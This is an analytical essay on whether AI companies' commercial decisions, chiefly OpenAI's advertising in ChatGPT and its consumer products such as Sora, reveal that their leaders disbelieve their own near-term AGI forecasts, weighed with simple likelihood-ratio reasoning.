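# AI companies' conduct and their claims that AGI is near

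## What the companies claim, and how conduct can count against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Experts disagree about when anyone will build it and how to tell when someone has. The best-known forecasts come from the leaders of three companies that are trying to build it: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet and makes Gemini. Since 2025, their forecasts have ranged from "within ten years" to "already here".

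In many respects, AI companies behave like ordinary technology firms. Between them, they sell advertising, launch shopping and video apps, and grant employees shares that take years to earn. Critics argue that people who expected AGI within a few years would not run a company this way. They conclude that the leaders do not believe their own forecasts, and sometimes also that AGI is far off. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what the leaders have forecast and how much a company's conduct can show about anyone's beliefs.

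### The forecasts and the definitions behind them

The leaders do not all mean the same thing by AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The newsletter techtrenches.dev, which is critical of OpenAI, cites press reports that a 2023 contract between the company and its partner Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since moved away from the word, which he called "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He talks more of superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Altman's own bar seems lower. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted him in Fortune as saying that AI able to make scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans would "start to feel like" superintelligence.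 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reports that he repeated his forecast of superintelligence at a summit in India in February 2026.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. He ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report from The New Stack quoted by the technology site Spyglass. OpenAI has a test that comes close to the charter's wording, called GDPval, which consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The techtrenches.dev site pointed out that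 OpenAI's launch materials for Astra included no GDPval score, but conceded that a high score would not have proved AGI and that a missing one does not disprove it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes about "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "country of geniuses", the equivalent of 50 million people who are each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

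Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, sets the most demanding standard for AGI. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said it requires physical skill and every cognitive capability humans have, including the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. A few months later, he gave a nearer date for AGI in a conversation at Stanford, whose transcript McDowell (2026) introduced. He gave a still nearer date in a Wall Street Journal profile that Kanchwala summarized in *'It's Soon'*. By then he had also proposed an "Einstein Test," in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity by itself.

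| Date | Speaker | Forecast | What he was forecasting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | "Another couple of years" | Superintelligence: AI that makes discoveries humans cannot make on their own | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| January 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | Perhaps 1–2 years, perhaps "considerably further out" | "Powerful AI": a country of geniuses | Amodei |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 5 to 10 years | AGI: all human cognitive capabilities, plus physical intelligence | Kantrowitz |
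| February 2026 | Altman, OpenAI | Within a couple of years | Early forms of superintelligence | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| June 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About 2030, give or take a year | AGI: "really general" AI | McDowell |
| September 2026 | Brockman, OpenAI | Already here, in his personal view | AGI, with the judgement left to users | Axios |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2 to 3 years | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Kanchwala |

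Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. In January 2026, Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* contrasted his cautious forecast with those of peers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said AGI could come as early as 2026 or 2027. Nine months later, his range had shifted from roughly 2031–2036 to 2028–2029, though the exact path is unclear because the Journal gave his earlier 2026 figure as three to five years. Amodei's forecast has hardly changed. In January 2025 he expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, and in January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be one to two years off. Both forecasts point to 2027 or early 2028. By late 2026, leaders at all three companies were expressing something close to a belief in short timelines, meaning that AGI will probably arrive within about five years.

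"Probably" matters here because people tend to drop hedges when they repeat a forecast. In his essay, Amodei allows that powerful AI could be much further off. Fortune (2026) reported, without that reservation, that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. In another passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that AI "cannot possibly be more than a few years" from beating humans at essentially everything, but only if exponential progress continues, "which is not certain". He is less guarded on stage. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that he told an audience models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two. Anyone comparing Amodei's conduct with his beliefs has to decide which of these forecasts he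 believes.

There is reason to doubt these statements, because a leader who says AGI is near makes his company sound valuable and faces few consequences if he is wrong. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain", and that "raising money" might be among the motives behind some of the messaging. OpenAI closed a funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June it confirmed that it had confidentially filed papers for a public share sale. Under its earlier contract with Microsoft, certain payments to Microsoft would have stopped once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The two companies removed that link in April 2026, so Brockman could welcome the AGI era in September without affecting the payments. Commercial motives explain Amodei's statements less well. In September he called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need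 to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. That could put off customers, although a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors.

### The argument from conduct

If talk is cheap, it makes sense to look at what people do. Hassabis himself reasoned this way in January, when he said that "actions speak louder than words" and asked why anyone who thought AGI was around the corner would bother with advertising. In general form the argument runs:

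1. The leaders of an AI company say that AGI is near.
2. Someone who believed that AGI was near would not do X.
3. The company does X.
4. Therefore its leaders do not believe that AGI is near.

The fourth line does not depend on the first premise. The first premise matters afterwards, when the argument turns to sincerity, because leaders who say something they do not believe are insincere. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which makes two assumptions.

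The argument depends partly on an assumption about what AGI will do to the world. Advertising or a ten-year lease would look foolish shortly before AGI only if AGI will quickly make advertising or offices worthless. Someone might expect that from the "country of geniuses" Amodei describes. Brockman uses the word more loosely. He thinks AGI has already arrived, and his company still sells subscriptions. In his sense of the word, AGI can be near while business goes on much as before, so premise 2 fails for almost any X. The argument works only against a leader who forecasts drastic change.

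Premise 2 also treats belief as all-or-nothing, but forecasts come in degrees. At Davos, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. A leader with that view would be reckless not to plan for a 2035 without AGI. Much of what looks like disbelief may be a hedge in case the leader's main expectation is wrong. The fourth line is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who does not believe that AGI is near may have no firm view, without believing that it is decades off.

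### From what leaders believe to when AGI will come

Many people who find the argument persuasive go on to a further conclusion, that AGI is in fact far away. It needs another premise:

5. If AGI were near, the leaders would know it.
6. Therefore AGI is not near.

Without premise 5, the argument has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. A broker may talk up a share he privately thinks worthless, and the share may still turn out to be valuable. Sincere claims can also be false. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that large language models, the technology under all the leading systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence. If he is right, the companies' leaders could sincerely believe AGI is near, and act on that belief in every decision, without AGI being any closer.

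Premise 5 has some merit, because leaders see unreleased models and internal results before anyone else. Hassabis describes the leading laboratories as the ones at the coalface. But people with that access have disagreed widely. In January 2026 Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI while his counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying they were close, and he then cut his estimate by more than half within the year. He also told the Stanford audience that there was "huge uncertainty". Inside knowledge probably makes the leaders better informed than most outsiders about the next model or two, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they know when AGI will come, which the second conclusion depends on.

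### How far one act should move an observer

Premise 2 is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which someone who believed AGI was near would be *less likely* to do X. Conduct is then evidence whose strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the act under one belief divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is near 1, the act provides almost no evidence for either belief.

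Suppose a company launches advertising. This example assumes for now that the company has a single view of AGI timelines, either long (AGI is probably more than ten years away) or short, with nothing in between. Before the launch, an observer thinks the two views are equally likely. She also thinks the company would launch ads with probability 0.9 if its timelines were long and 0.6 if they were short.

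Now imagine 200 such companies, 100 of each kind. Ninety of those with long timelines launch ads, and so do 60 of those with short timelines. Of the 150 that launch, 90 have long timelines, or 60%. The same result comes from multiplying odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. The launch has moved her from 50% to 60%, which is hardly an unmasking.

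If instead only 10 of the 100 companies with short timelines would launch ads, then 90 of the 100 that launch have long timelines. The ratio is 9, and her probability that the company has long timelines rises to 90%, even though companies with long timelines behave the same way in both cases. A critic therefore shows little by arguing only that advertising makes sense if AGI is far off. The critic also has to show that advertising makes little sense if AGI is near, which is the hard part.

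The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. An observer who began with a 20% chance that the company held long timelines would end at about 27% in the weaker case and 69% in the stronger. Holding back from ads is evidence too. In the weaker case, 10 companies with long timelines and 40 with short ones do not launch ads, so an observer who began at even odds and sees a company hold back should lower her estimate of long timelines to 20%. That is a shift of 30 points, compared with 10 for a launch, because most companies in this case launch ads whatever their timelines.

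The leaders' conduct is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than about what they believe, because their beliefs may be wrong. This example assumes that the leaders are fair but fallible judges, with a 70% chance of holding long timelines if AGI is far off and a 30% chance if it is near. It also assumes that near and far start out equally likely, and that the true date affects the leaders' conduct only through their beliefs. In the weaker case, where there is a 60% chance that they hold long timelines, the chance that AGI is far off is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. In the stronger case, where there is a 90% chance that they hold long timelines, it is 66%. If the leaders' beliefs were no better than coin tosses, the chance would stay at 50% no matter how clearly their conduct revealed those beliefs.

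These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But if a critic and a defender each wrote down their own estimates, they would at least find out where they disagree.

### When conduct is informative

An act has a likelihood ratio well away from 1 only if it meets three conditions.

*The people who decide on the act hold the belief.* If a product manager who never thinks about AGI decides to add a shopping button, the button is about equally likely to appear whether or not the chief executive expects AGI soon, so the ratio is close to 1. Acts that a leader personally chose, or had to approve against resistance, are stronger evidence.

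*The act leaves those people worse off if the belief is true.* One way to check is to compare the time an investment takes to pay off with the forecast. For someone who expects AGI in two years, a product that earns back its cost in eight months is no sacrifice, but one that breaks even only in 2035 would be. The same act can therefore count against one leader and not another. An investment with a five-year payoff fit what Hassabis said in January 2026, but fit poorly with Amodei's forecast of one to two years. The people who decide must also bear the loss themselves. If shareholders or a successor would bear it, the decision-makers can believe in short timelines and go ahead anyway.

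*No other motive explains the act equally well.* A rival motive makes the act more likely even among people with short timelines, which moves the ratio back towards 1. The most obvious is money, because training frontier models is very expensive and a company that expects AGI soon may want revenue even more urgently. Another is competition. Hassabis describes the laboratories as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which anyone who takes extra time to make a system safer loses ground to someone who does not. A leader in that position can fear what is coming and still act as a complacent one would. If a rival motive explains only part of what a company did, such as launching a product but not the size of the launch, the rest can still be evidence.

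These conditions apply equally to conduct that seems to confirm the leaders' forecasts. Heavy spending can make sense without AGI, so it does not prove that a company means what it says. A defender of OpenAI might cite the training of Astra, the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialized processors. But in research that Kahn cites, the consulting firm Cognizant estimated that AI as it stood in January 2026 could already unlock about $4.5 trillion in US labor productivity. A company that expected no AGI for twenty years could want a share of that.

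### Whose belief?

Premise 1 is about leaders and premise 3 is about a company. The argument moves from one to the other as if a company, like a person, had one view of the future, but a company of thousands of people does not.

Leaders of the same company disagree about AGI, so what a company appears to believe can depend on whom one asks. At OpenAI, Altman finds the term AGI of little use, while Brockman thinks the company has reached it. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, believes that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). At Meta the split was wider. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was pursuing superintelligence, while LeCun, then one of its most senior scientists, thought the company's approach could not achieve it. LeCun said the view made him unpopular, and he left in November 2025.

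The people below and around a company's leaders have other time horizons. A finance department budgets for the next few years because that is its job. Investors may have bought in expecting a profitable software company, and the board has to weigh their interests. An engineer who joined to build a video app may have no opinion about AGI. The company's conduct results from bargaining among all of them.

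Bargaining of this kind can lead a company to act in a way that misrepresents what even most of its decision-makers believe. Say three directors vote on a ten-year office lease. One thinks AGI is near but expects the office to be worth having anyway. Another thinks AGI is far off and wants the lease. The third thinks AGI is near and the lease is a waste of money. The lease passes two to one. An outsider who saw only the signed contract would conclude that the board thought AGI was far off, although two of the three directors believe it is near.

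A company's conduct can also reflect beliefs its leaders no longer hold, because companies keep to budgets and contracts long after the people who signed them have changed their minds, and sometimes after those people have changed jobs. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and said that AGI was "close at hand" (*Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the running of the laboratory. In January, Hassabis had expected AGI in the 2030s. By October he expected it before the end of the decade, and Kavukcuoglu would have been carrying out any spending plan that the laboratory had drawn up in January.

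## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT is a better example for the argument from conduct than most, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said publicly that he did not want them. He presumably thought about the choice before going against his stated preference, so nobody can attribute it to a product manager who never thinks about AGI.

### From "last resort" to a $3 billion pace

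Altman told US legislators in 2023 that he preferred subscriptions but did not rule out ads, B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported. He was blunter at Harvard's Memorial Church, where he spoke on May 1, 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024), telling the audience, "I hate ads." An essay reprinted in DT Next as *For whose sake* quotes him as adding that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service" and that he found mixing them with AI "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) says the plan was for "rich" people to keep paying for access. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Spiraling* quotes Altman calling ads a "last resort for us as a business model".

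OpenAI turned to ads twenty months later. On January 16, 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, set out the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Adults in the United States would see ads below ChatGPT's answers if they used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would stay free of ads. A mock-up showed an ad for hot sauce below recipes for a Mexican dinner party. Simo promised that ads would not influence the answers and that OpenAI would never sell users' conversations to advertisers.

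The tests began on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose each ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. People on the free version could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

In under two months the pilot reached $100 million in annualized revenue, or about $8 million a month. In May, OpenAI opened a self-serve platform where businesses could buy ads without an agency. It also dropped its $50,000 minimum and let advertisers pay by the click, as Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* reported.

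On August 31, OpenAI announced that ads had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). A few days earlier, agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). By September 24, OpenAI listed 63 countries where advertisers could buy ads, up from one in April (Rijo, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026).

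In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the latest figure for the ad business, $3 billion annualized, but she extrapolated it from a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on November 30. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the annualized rate was $2 billion before the holiday period. The two rates equal about $8 million and $5.5 million a day, so the difference may reflect little more than a single day of heavy shopping.

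Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Ads made up about 4% of that at their ordinary pace and 6% at their Cyber Monday pace.

### A plan for 2030

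OpenAI expects the share to grow a great deal. In spring 2026 it showed investors a forecast of its annual ad revenue through 2030, which Axios obtained from a person familiar with the presentations (*Scoop*, 2026).

| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | $38.5 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | $91.5 billion |
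| 2030 | $100 billion | $191.5 billion |

To reach the last figure, OpenAI's products would need 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, and the company would have to take business from Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, which dominate the advertising market. In August 2026 ChatGPT had a little over 1 billion weekly users. At $2 billion a year, ads earn OpenAI roughly $2 per user. The 2030 forecast works out at about $36 per user, so OpenAI was telling investors that it would have nearly three times as many users and earn about eighteen times as much from each.

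These dates seem odd given Altman's February forecast, which put early forms of superintelligence at about early 2028. In the forecast OpenAI gave investors, 80% of the ad revenue comes in 2029 and 2030, after the date its chief executive gave.

How odd this forecast is depends on what Altman thinks superintelligence will do. Someone who expects Amodei's "country of geniuses" by 2028 should find it strange to predict that in 2030 people will be choosing meal kits with a chatbot's help while a handful of firms compete to show them sponsored ones. Altman sets a lower bar for superintelligence, and after it is met, people might still want hot sauce and companies might still advertise it. If so, an advertising business in 2030 is compatible with superintelligence in 2028, but the forecast suggests that Altman expects superintelligence to change daily life less than the word implies.

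It is also doubtful whether a forecast counts as conduct. Figures in an investor presentation are claims made to people whose money the company wants, and adding a column for 2030 takes little effort. Finance staff would have to fill in that column whatever Altman believed, and nobody knows how to account for superintelligence in a financial forecast. OpenAI's actual conduct has been to build an advertising platform, recruit advertisers and put some of its users' trust at risk. Those acts are easier to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near, because they began to earn money within weeks.

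### Hassabis's question

The week after OpenAI's announcement, Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis in front of an audience at Davos and brought up a joke he had seen on social media, that these people are nowhere close to AGI if their business model is advertising. "I think those are tells," Hassabis said. Referring to Altman and others who were claiming that AGI was around the corner, he asked, "why would you bother with ads then?" He called it "a reasonable question to ask" but did not develop it into a full argument.

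Hassabis had reasons to like the question. He ran the laboratory behind Gemini, ChatGPT's rival. Earlier in the same interview, when Kantrowitz relayed Altman's wish that everyone would agree AGI had already "whooshed by", Hassabis had objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". His own forecast was cautious, so the question was awkward for people who expected AGI sooner, but not for him. His parent company, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising, a market that OpenAI was about to enter. These interests don't answer the question, but they are a reason not to treat his remark as a disinterested expert's verdict.

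His account of Google's plans also fits the test poorly. He said Google had no plans "at the moment" to put ads in the Gemini app and would watch how ChatGPT's experiment went. His reason, which was unrelated to AGI, was that people may want to share their whole lives with an assistant and need to be confident that it is working for them and not for an advertiser.

The way Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each make money explains their decisions about chatbot ads better than their leaders' timelines do, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern. If advertising were a sign of long timelines, Google should have been the most eager to put ads in its chatbot, since Hassabis had the longest timelines of the three leaders, and both Anthropic and OpenAI should have held back. Google can pay for Gemini out of its other advertising. Anthropic, which bought a Super Bowl commercial to declare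 that Claude would stay free of ads, has done especially well with businesses that pay for access to its models. OpenAI, which put ads in ChatGPT, has a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing.

By October, Hassabis's views had moved much closer to those of the people he had been questioning. If Google put ads in Gemini now, someone could fairly ask him why the company was bothering with them.

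### The financing reply

One explanation for the ads is that OpenAI thinks AGI is near and needs money to get there first. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* (Popst, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong early that year, sets this out at length. It opens with a list of fourteen inferences of the form "if the superintelligence were near, this company wouldn't be doing that", starting with OpenAI's ads.

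The reply starts from Popst's estimate that the cost of building a state-of-the-art model rises tenfold every two years. A company that paid for this out of its own revenue, even if that revenue was growing fast, would lose to a rival that was willing to run ever larger losses and had investors to cover them. Any company that wants to be first therefore has to keep raising money from outside.

On this account, investors back revenue they can model, and revenue lags well behind what the systems can do. A chief executive might privately plan to build a superintelligence, have it invent a hundred new drugs and patent them all, but investors would not believe him if he told them. They can, however, calculate the revenue from a share of online sales or from a given amount of advertising per user.

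Having promised such a business, the company has to deliver it. If it tells investors that ChatGPT will carry ads and a year later there are none, they will doubt its ability to carry out anything else, and the next round of funding will be harder. On this view, a company may build a business that it expects superintelligence to make meaningless, and regard the effort as part of the price of reaching superintelligence. (Popst also treats such businesses as a hedge in case AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a point that bears more on OpenAI's shopping and video products.)

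Popst offers no testimony from investors or from OpenAI, so the reply can be judged only by how well it fits the events. It fits fairly well on costs. Costs that grow tenfold every two years grow a little over threefold a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly kept up with that rate in 2025, rising from roughly $6 billion to more than $20 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*), but fell behind it in 2026, when revenue rose about two and a half times, to $50 billion.

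OpenAI's need for cash was also growing. In January, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) linked the company's move into advertising with internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss for the year. By December, OpenAI was reportedly expecting to burn $45 billion in cash. Loss and cash burn are different measures, but such a large gap suggests spending well beyond the original plan.

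There is also evidence that investors look at revenue. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target. At the same time, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it was asking for. Forlini suggested that slowing growth might be one cause. Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era three months earlier, but that does not seem to have reassured investors about the revenue.

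Advertising observers also saw the ads as part of a pitch to investors. Axios described OpenAI as trying to convince investors, including future public shareholders, that it had several sources of revenue that would grow with its spending on computing. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, had "something of a chuckle" at the August announcement. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thought Altman was hoping to repeat Google's rise to its 2004 share sale, in which a start-up reaches a billion dollars in revenue and then persuades investors that it can keep growing indefinitely.

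The evidence that a promise to investors forced OpenAI to sell ads in ChatGPT is weaker. The forecast that Axios obtained was shown to investors when the ad tests were already under way, so it cannot explain why the tests began. It may explain why OpenAI then moved quickly, dropping the minimum spend for advertisers and expanding ads to dozens of countries within a few months.

OpenAI gives a different reason for its ads. In January Simo wrote that the company's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that its pursuit of advertising was "always in support of that mission". In February OpenAI explained that keeping the free version and Go fast and reliable takes a lot of infrastructure, which ads help to pay for. By this account, the money keeps ChatGPT cheap for people who would not otherwise pay, and the ads have nothing to do with investors. Both explanations could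 be true, because free users cost money to serve, and a company that can show a way to earn money from them can make a better case to investors for the value of its next billion users.

### Whether ads bring in enough, soon enough

The financing reply works only if the money arrives before AGI and there is enough of it to matter. Ads easily meet the first condition. Their annualized revenue reached $100 million within two months and $1 billion within seven, well within even the shortest of the leaders' AGI forecasts.

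They do much worse on size. OpenAI has not published its ad revenue for 2026, but its milestones allow a generous estimate. Suppose ads earned at the $100 million pace from the first day of testing through March, at the $1 billion pace from April to August, at the $2 billion pace from September to November, and at the Cyber Monday pace throughout December. This is generous because the ads reached the pace assumed for each period only at its end, or on its best day. Even so, the total for the year is only about $1.2 billion, and OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion. If the reply is right that a promised revenue line must be delivered, the company is not delivering this one on time.

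OpenAI was burning $45 billion a year, so $1.2 billion would keep it going for about ten days. The $1.2 billion is revenue, before the cost of selling the ads and running the chatbot that displays them. Without ads, OpenAI's computing budget in 2026 would not have been noticeably different. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at the current rate.

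A leader who expects superintelligence in early 2028 cannot be counting on ad revenue to pay for it. In February OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. If every ad forecast came true, ads would have brought in $13.5 billion by the end of 2027, about 2% of that sum, and $38.5 billion by the end of 2028, about 6%. They would have covered almost a third by the end of 2030.

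Ads could also help OpenAI raise money, because each extra dollar of annual revenue can add more than a dollar to its valuation. Suppose investors value the company at 15 times its annualized revenue, a little less than the March valuation of $852 billion divided by today's $50 billion. Ads at their ordinary pace of $2 billion a year would then add $30 billion to the valuation. If OpenAI sold a tenth of itself to new investors, it would raise $3 billion more than it would without ads. That is more than a year of ad revenue, but it would cover less than a month of cash burn.

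The sums become large only when investors pay for future ad revenue. Even with revenue of $50 billion in 2030, half of what OpenAI has forecast, an advertising business could plausibly be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and if investors believe in it they will pay for some of it now. So the financing reply holds up in a narrower form: ads can help pay for the race to AGI, but mainly because of what investors expect them to earn years from now.

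This is awkward for anyone who uses the reply to defend Altman's sincerity. Investors who pay today for advertising in 2030 are betting that 2030 will be a fairly ordinary year, with shoppers, brands and a market for shoppers' attention. If Altman expects something much stranger by then, he is raising money on a future he does not believe in. Defending him against the charge of misleading the public about AGI then suggests that he is less than candid with his investors. This problem goes away if he thinks an ordinary 2030 is reasonably likely, or if the superintelligence he predicts would leave the advertising market intact, but in either case his public forecasts mean less than they seem to.

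### Whether the reply would excuse any business

A critic can fairly object that every business tries to make money. If needing money for AGI excuses selling ads, it might equally excuse opening a chain of restaurants, and then no commercial decision could count as evidence against a company's claim that AGI is near.

If its defenders apply it consistently, the reply justifies only some businesses. It justifies one that earns quickly or that investors are likely to fund in advance, but not one that would earn nothing until the 2030s and that no investor wanted. It also fails if the business takes much of the computing power and model-training staff that a company racing to AGI is shortest of. A restaurant chain would earn too slowly and would probably make little sense to investors. Ads earn quickly enough, and judging by the past year, investors and the trade press take them seriously.

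Computing power is a harder test of whether OpenAI acts as if AGI is near. The 2030 forecast depends on nearly tripling OpenAI's weekly users, and serving them takes processors that could be training a better model. A company that was sure of reaching superintelligence by 2028 might prefer to limit free use. OpenAI says ads pay for the infrastructure that free users need. That may become true, but ads bring in about $2 per user per year, so it is unlikely to be true yet. The company could also say that it needs a large audience for other reasons, such as keeping people from switching to Gemini.

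Anthropic's example shows that ads were not the only way to fund AGI development. It faces similar training costs, and Amodei's timelines are at least as short as Altman's, yet it sold to businesses, kept Claude free of ads and went public in November. OpenAI could not simply have copied this, because it already had a huge number of people using ChatGPT at home. It has since pushed hard to sell to businesses too, and says its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. But Altman had other options, such as tighter limits on free use, and he chose advertising, which he had once called a last resort.

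An observer could reasonably conclude that a company in OpenAI's position was very likely to launch ads if its leaders had long AGI timelines, and only somewhat less likely if they had short ones. If she put the chances at 90% and 75%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and a 50% belief that the leaders had long timelines would rise to about 55%. These numbers are guesses, but the shift would be much larger only if she thought that a company spending $45 billion and serving a billion users would probably forgo ad revenue if its leaders had short timelines.

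Her argument would be stronger with information about what the ads displace. If OpenAI had moved some of its best researchers from training models to choosing ads, or had delayed a training run to free up processors for ad-supported users, the financing reply would be much weaker, because the company would be slowing down the work that the money was supposed to fund. In its announcements about its ad business, OpenAI gives the revenue and the numbers of advertisers and countries, but nothing about researchers or processors.

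## Sora, shopping and other consumer products

OpenAI has not disclosed what its ads displace, but it has been more open about Sora, a video app that used so much computing power that the company gave it up. Critics also point to a checkout inside ChatGPT, a web browser called Atlas, and an option for erotic conversations, all of which OpenAI launched or announced in autumn 2025. They ask why a company close to AGI would bother with any of these products. By December 2026, none of the four existed in the form OpenAI first planned.

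| Product | Launch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos | September 2025 | Closed since April 26, 2026 |
| Instant Checkout, for buying goods inside ChatGPT | September 2025 | Cut back since March 2026 |
| Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in | October 2025 | Closed since August 9, 2026; browsing continues inside ChatGPT |
| "Adult mode", for erotic conversations | Announced October 2025, never launched | On hold since March 2026 |

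### Why OpenAI retreated

Sora turned typed descriptions into short, realistic videos. Users could insert themselves into the videos and share them in a feed like TikTok's. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal fell through before either company had paid the other, when OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora.

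The company told reporters that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) quotes Altman saying on a podcast in April that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power and product staff on a new generation of "automated researchers and companies". That suggests some of the freed capacity was meant for research, although OpenAI could also sell automated companies. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was moving resources to more profitable investments. Sora's researchers kept working on simulations of the physical world, now for robotics. Outside developers could use the video model for longer than the public could, but their access would end on September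 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI did not cite computing power when it explained why it was cutting back Instant Checkout. The feature let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving a conversation, and OpenAI planned to add Shopify merchants. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, the interviewer told Altman that some social networks had dropped similar features because shoppers bought less that way. He thought OpenAI's version was better for everyone, but conceded that "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned".

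Instant Checkout had fallen short within six months. In early March, Shopify's president said that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than on Walmart's own site. OpenAI said in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it worked on helping people find products. It did not remove the feature altogether, and its documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Forrester's *Agentic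 Payments in B2C Commerce* found that merchants' apps inside ChatGPT could technically take payments, but that most seemed to send customers to the merchants' own sites.

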